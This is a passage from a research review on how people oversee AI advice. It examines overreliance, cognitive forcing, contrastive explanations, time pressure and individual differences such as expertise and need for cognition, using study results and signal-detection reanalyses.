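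People rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task more difficult. Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. People who found the task harder were better at identifying the main source when the AI was wrong, but worse when it was right. The extra effort may have made them less willing to accept any answer.

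In the worked example, forcing makes people do part of the work of checking in advance. A doctor who has already diagnosed the patient herself needs little further effort to notice that the AI disagrees.

Forcing people to answer questions helps only if the questions direct them to something useful. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Some first answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some answered "what if" questions about changing a key step, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing cognitive load, but people found the "what if" questions more helpful. Doing both may have been worse than doing one. The "what if" questions are closer to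 a counterfactual explanation, so thinking about an alternative was not the most effective use of people's effort in this study.

### Contrasts in a learning task

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) measured workload and learning with a contrastive chatbot. Each of the 85 participants, mostly university students, used one of four chatbots to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. One chatbot only answered questions. The others asked people to explain answers in their own words, gave hints, or presented counterarguments, plausible wrong answers and questions about how the answers differed.

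The paper's statistical results are weaker than its conclusion that the contrastive chatbot demanded a lot of mental effort without frustrating people. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the four chatbots (p = 0.647), although it was much higher for the puzzle than for the concept. People who used the contrastive chatbot scored higher on the puzzle than those who used the ordinary one, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.080). Only the chatbot that gave hints produced a significant gain (p = 0.002).

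One reason may be that people could skip the contrastive questions. They saw about 2.5 sets per task and answered about 0.8. The three special chatbots also gave shorter answers than the ordinary one and offered summaries and quizzes, so any difference might not have come from the contrast. The experiment measured what people learned, not whether they could find errors in what the chatbot said.

### Time pressure and competing tasks

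Ratings can show whether people found a task demanding, but researchers have to vary the demands to find out how they affect overreliance. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) added time pressure by displaying timers while people chose medicines for imaginary aliens. People could work out the answer from rules on the screen, and the AI explained its recommendation with one intermediate step that they could check. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one.

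In the main comparison, part of an experiment with 316 people, the timer had a recommended limit of one minute per alien, but people could go over it. Overreliance here includes accepting a second-best medicine.

| When people saw the AI's advice | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds, no timer | Seconds, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
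| Before deciding | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 |
| After a first decision | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 |
| Never | – | – | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 |

Time pressure significantly increased overreliance when the AI's advice came first (p = 0.008). Accuracy barely fell, because people who relied on the AI more also avoided many mistakes they would have made alone.

An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant increase (p = 0.13). Each person worked both with and without the timer, and those who had got used to hurrying kept working quickly once it was gone, which may have hidden the effect.

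Time pressure does not always make people rely on AI more. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which people made a decision before seeing the AI's advice. They usually relied on the advice less when they had less time to reconsider. Hurried people may choose the easiest option, which is to accept the recommendation if they see it first and to keep their own answer if they have already given one.

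The evidence from medical images is weaker. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology study, measured reliance on AI advice on a scale from 0 to 1. Average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. These averages combine good and bad advice, so they do not show whether people accepted more errors under time pressure.

Adding a second task is another way to increase mental load, but it can be hard to make the task demanding enough. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) asked people to judge whether voices were real while doing a simple memory task. The effect on accuracy was unclear, and only 11 of 30 people found judging the voices easier without the memory task. Participants also had no AI advice to accept or reject.

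No experiment seems to have compared contrastive explanations with one-sided ones under cognitive load or time pressure. The outcome is hard to predict because a contrast can shorten an explanation or lengthen it. A doctor with a full waiting room might benefit a lot from a contrast that lets her check an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia with one look at the X-ray. If she has to weigh two diagnoses against several findings, she may read only the reasons given for pneumonia and accept the AI's diagnosis.

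## Which overseers benefit

The same contrast can be harder for one overseer to process than for another. The people who find it hardest may plausibly also gain the least from it, but cognitive load can differ between people for several reasons.

Two doctors who read the same comparison of pneumonia with heart failure may differ in working memory (ability), what they know about lung disease (knowledge), how much they enjoy difficult cases (motivation), or how tired they are (momentary load). A hospital can teach its doctors about lungs and shorten their shifts, but it can't do much about their working memory. The experiments with timers and second tasks varied momentary load, while those below mostly measured motivation or knowledge.

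### How people rate different contrasts

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues asked 698 people to each read one of six scenarios and rank six explanations of the AI's decision. The scenarios were a refused loan, a driving app's prediction of a late arrival, a good or bad medical diagnosis, and a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation.

| Explanation | What it compares the case with | Length |
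|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | All the causes |
| Counterfactual | The same person in different circumstances | Short |
| Contrast with another person | Someone who got the opposite outcome | Short |
| Contrast with the past | The same person earlier, with the opposite outcome | Short |
| Similar case, brief | Someone who got the same outcome | Short |
| Similar case, full | Someone who got the same outcome | All the causes |

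The contrast with another person has the same form as Lipton's question about Smith and Jones. The contrast with the past answers Miller's question about why a system gave P this time but Q last time.

People ranked the complete explanation highest for detail, understandability, usefulness, trust and overall preference. They found it easier to pick out the important information in the shorter explanations, including all three contrastive ones, but said the complete explanation best helped them understand the decision.

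Preferences also varied with the scenario. For the refused loan, the counterfactual and the contrast with another person were the most popular. For the bad diagnosis, the contrast with another person did about as well as the complete explanation. For the late arrival, the contrast with the past did about as well as the complete explanation. Some preferences had little to do with effort. For example, fourteen people wrote that they disliked being compared with others. That objection may not apply to a doctor, who is reading about a patient rather than herself.

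Ahn and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether contrasts are harder for some people than for others. They tested whether age, sex, education and decision-making style predicted how people rated the load of each explanation, and found no significant link with extraneous load (here, the difficulty of separating important from unimportant information) or germane load (here, how much the explanation improved understanding).

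The survey is not strong evidence against the claim either. It used one question for each kind of load and one statement for each decision-making style, so random variation in the answers could hide a weak link. People also ranked the explanations against one another, so someone who found all six exhausting would give the same average rank as someone who found them all easy. The rankings could show only whether some people found contrasts harder than the other explanations. The survey also did not measure working memory.

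Participants also did not have to find any errors. The instructions described the AI as reliable and accurate, and participants reported how well they felt they understood its decisions. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth has shown that people often misjudge their own understanding.

### Liking for effort

Need for cognition is a stable liking for effortful thinking. Questionnaires measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". It is a form of motivation, so a person can score high and still be bad at hard problems.

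If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, those who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, should check more. The evidence is mixed. In the cognitive forcing experiment with pictures of meals, people high in need for cognition generally did better, and those low in it found the task more demanding. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that need for cognition affected overreliance in difficult mazes, though the mazes may have been too hard for almost everyone.

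In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) used contrastive explanations in another experiment on meals. When people saw an explanation without a recommendation, those high in need for cognition learned more than those low in it. This may be because people had to work out the answer from the explanation themselves. But the AI was always right, so the experiment could not measure how well people find errors.

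*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested whether need for cognition affected people's decisions when an AI made mistakes. Need for cognition is a measure of motivation, although the title refers to capabilities. After a practice session, 288 people each accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One group had no AI help, another saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four more groups saw all of this plus a different kind of explanation each. The AI was right about five of the eight applications.

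Among the 192 people who saw explanations, need for cognition made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.78) or to how difficult they found the decisions (p = 0.47). The odds of a correct decision were 1.03 times as high for people with a high need for cognition as for those with a low one (95% interval about 0.85 to 1.25), so the true difference in accuracy is probably no more than six percentage points either way. This comparison pooled all four kinds of explanation, so it can't show whether need for cognition affects how much people gain from any one of them.

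In Cau and Spano's study, people low in need for cognition (those who tend to dislike effortful thinking) and people high in it both ranked the explanations as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Cau and Spano had expected the low group to give the explanations the least weight. The rankings are self-reports, and people may not remember accurately what influenced them.

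Explanations that people find harder to understand may still help them. The counterfactual explanations showed three altered applications that would have changed the AI's answer, and people rated them harder to understand than a chart of each feature's influence. But in an unplanned analysis, when the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct decision were about 2.4 times as high for people who saw these explanations as for people without AI help. When the AI was right, the two groups' odds were about the same. The paper emphasises that people relied more on the AI's correct predictions. The figures fit a drop in acceptance of wrong predictions better, because with only two possible decisions, deciding correctly when the AI was wrong meant rejecting its prediction. The planned comparison of overall accuracy narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance, so the result needs replication.

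### Willingness to consider the other side

Actively open-minded thinking is a disposition to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. It seems particularly relevant to contrastive explanations, which may present reasons against the answer a person would have chosen. Buçinca and colleagues measured actively open-minded thinking and need for cognition before the exercise experiment. The table shows the share of the final five tasks that each group got right without help, adjusted for starting scores.

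| What people saw earlier | High open-minded thinking | Low open-minded thinking | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Contrast with a random foil | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

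When the contrastive explanations used a predicted foil, people high in open-minded thinking learned significantly more than people low in it (p = 0.01). Need for cognition made no significant difference in any comparison.

These tests compared different people who had read the same kind of explanation. To find out who benefits from a contrast, one has to compare how much each group gained from it. Replacing a one-sided explanation with a predicted-foil contrast raised the score by 0.12 in the group high in open-minded thinking and by 0.04 in the other. The gains differ by 0.08. Each of the four averages has a standard error of about 0.03, so the standard error of this difference is

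√(0.03² + 0.03² + 0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.06

That gives a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.20, so the two groups may have gained the same amount. The two need-for-cognition groups each gained 0.09, but the interval for the difference between them is about −0.12 to 0.12. The experiment therefore can't establish that open-minded thinking matters more than need for cognition.

A difference between two groups' gains is hard to detect because its standard error is twice that of the average gain. The average gain here was also 0.08, so detecting a difference of that size between groups takes about four times as many people as detecting the average gain. The one-sided and predicted-foil conditions together had about 260 people. A reliable test would need about 1,000, or about 4,000 if the true difference were half as large.

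The last row of the table also fits poorly with the idea that open-minded people benefit because they take opposing arguments seriously. In that condition, people saw a direct argument against their own answer whenever it differed from the AI's, yet the two groups learned almost equally.

Mental load doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. After the experiment, participants rated how mentally demanding the task was, and the average rating did not differ significantly between conditions. Among people with AI help, the ratings were also uncorrelated with learning. This was again a single question, asked once, so it could have missed differences in effort between individual explanations. Buçinca and colleagues did not report overreliance separately for these groups, so the results concern only what people learned.

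### Ability and cognitive style

Researchers have rarely measured participants' ability. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations based on similar examples with ones based on features. High-ability participants made somewhat better use of correct advice when given examples, but low-ability participants did not. The evidence for this improvement was weak, with a 90% interval of 1.6% to 28.6%. Examples also made participants overall less likely to keep their own answer when the AI was wrong. This suggests that examples mainly made people more willing to follow the AI, rather than better at judging it.

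No published experiment seems to have measured overseers' working memory and then compared contrastive with one-sided explanations. The nearest evidence is that students with worse memory scores in Gaviria and Corredor's study tended to overestimate their understanding, but they were not checking an AI's output.

Cognitive style is a person's habitual way of processing information, such as a preference for words or pictures, and doesn't necessarily make them better or worse at a task overall. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) asked 136 people to identify birds, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and an explanation. The explanation was either text or a set of example pictures, and it could be wrong even when the suggestion was right. Incorrect explanations affected both how people relied on the AI and how well they did with it. Cognitive style also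 affected people's decisions, and its effect depended on whether the explanation used words or pictures.

This experiment compared explanation formats and did not test contrastive explanations against one-sided ones. It does suggest that a contrast might suit one doctor better as a sentence and another as two X-rays side by side. Giving everyone both formats could be risky. According to earlier research cited in *AI Knows Best?*, incorrect pictures and incorrect text can reinforce each other, although people are more likely to question the AI if the two conflict.

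### Knowing the answer already

Knowledge may matter more than personality, because someone who already knows the answer needs an explanation less. In the exam experiment, before showing participants the AI's answer to each problem, Palod and colleagues asked them whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem given more time, or could not solve it.

The table shows how often people then judged the AI's answer correctly. The paper does not give the number of judgments in each cell, but the numbers in brackets reproduce its percentages.

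| Familiarity with the problem | Answer alone | One-sided explanation | Two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% (35) | 76.9% (13) | 61.5% (13) |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% (97) | 61.0% (105) | 64.0% (89) |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% (60) | 51.2% (82) | 56.7% (90) |

People were more accurate with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone when they might have solved the problem, but less accurate when they said they knew the answer. Educational psychologists have found a similar pattern, the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who already know the material. An argument that an answer might be wrong could make someone doubt what they know.

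The figures for people who knew the answer are too uncertain to show how either kind of explanation affects them. They got 8 of 13 judgments right with two-sided explanations and 10 of 13 with one-sided ones. The 18.5-point difference from the answer alone is uncertain by about 30 points either way. Unlike everyone else, these people also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so their results reflect both their knowledge and the effect of deciding first.

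In the middle row, which is more informative, two-sided explanations outperform the answer alone by 16.6 points, give or take about 14. That range would probably be wider if it accounted for each person making several judgments. Two-sided explanations outperform one-sided ones by only 3 points.

The same counts imply that people in the middle row accepted 61% of the right answers and 33% of the wrong ones with two-sided explanations, compared with 72% and 53% with one-sided explanations. This gives a d′ of about 0.7 for two-sided explanations and 0.5 for one-sided ones, a difference that could easily be chance. As in the experiment as a whole, people may have accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations mostly because they were stricter about accepting any answer.

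Familiarity may also have distorted the overall comparison. Participants in the answer-alone group said they knew the answer to about 18% of the problems, compared with 7% in the two-sided group. They said this before seeing any explanation, so the explanations can't have caused the difference. The answer-alone group may have included more people who knew the material, or thought they did.

### Experts and novices

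Expertise may affect how readily an overseer accepts AI advice, as well as what she knows. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to rely on AI too little and novices too much. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice.

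Expertise doesn't always make people sceptical. Spitzer and colleagues describe a chess experiment in which it lowered trust in the AI, but also a manufacturing study in which people with more expertise were more accepting of explanations. Expertise also doesn't guarantee a better response to an explanation. In Lee and Chew's study of stroke patients, counterfactuals seemed to help laypeople tell right outputs from wrong ones but mainly made the seven therapists stricter.

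The same explanation could therefore help an expert and harm a novice, even if neither gets better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose an expert has a d′ of 1.5 and is reluctant to accept the AI's outputs (c = 0.6), while a novice has a d′ of 0.5 and accepts them readily (c = −0.6). A persuasive contrastive explanation lowers c by 0.4 for both and leaves d′ unchanged. The table shows the effect on 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

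| Overseer | Right outputs rejected, before | Right outputs rejected, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 396 | 262 | 9 | 17 |
| Novice | 178 | 95 | 64 | 77 |

With the contrast, the expert rejects 134 fewer correct outputs and accepts 8 more wrong ones, while the novice rejects 83 fewer correct outputs and accepts about 14 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the contrast reduces the total harm from the expert's decisions but increases the harm from the novice's.
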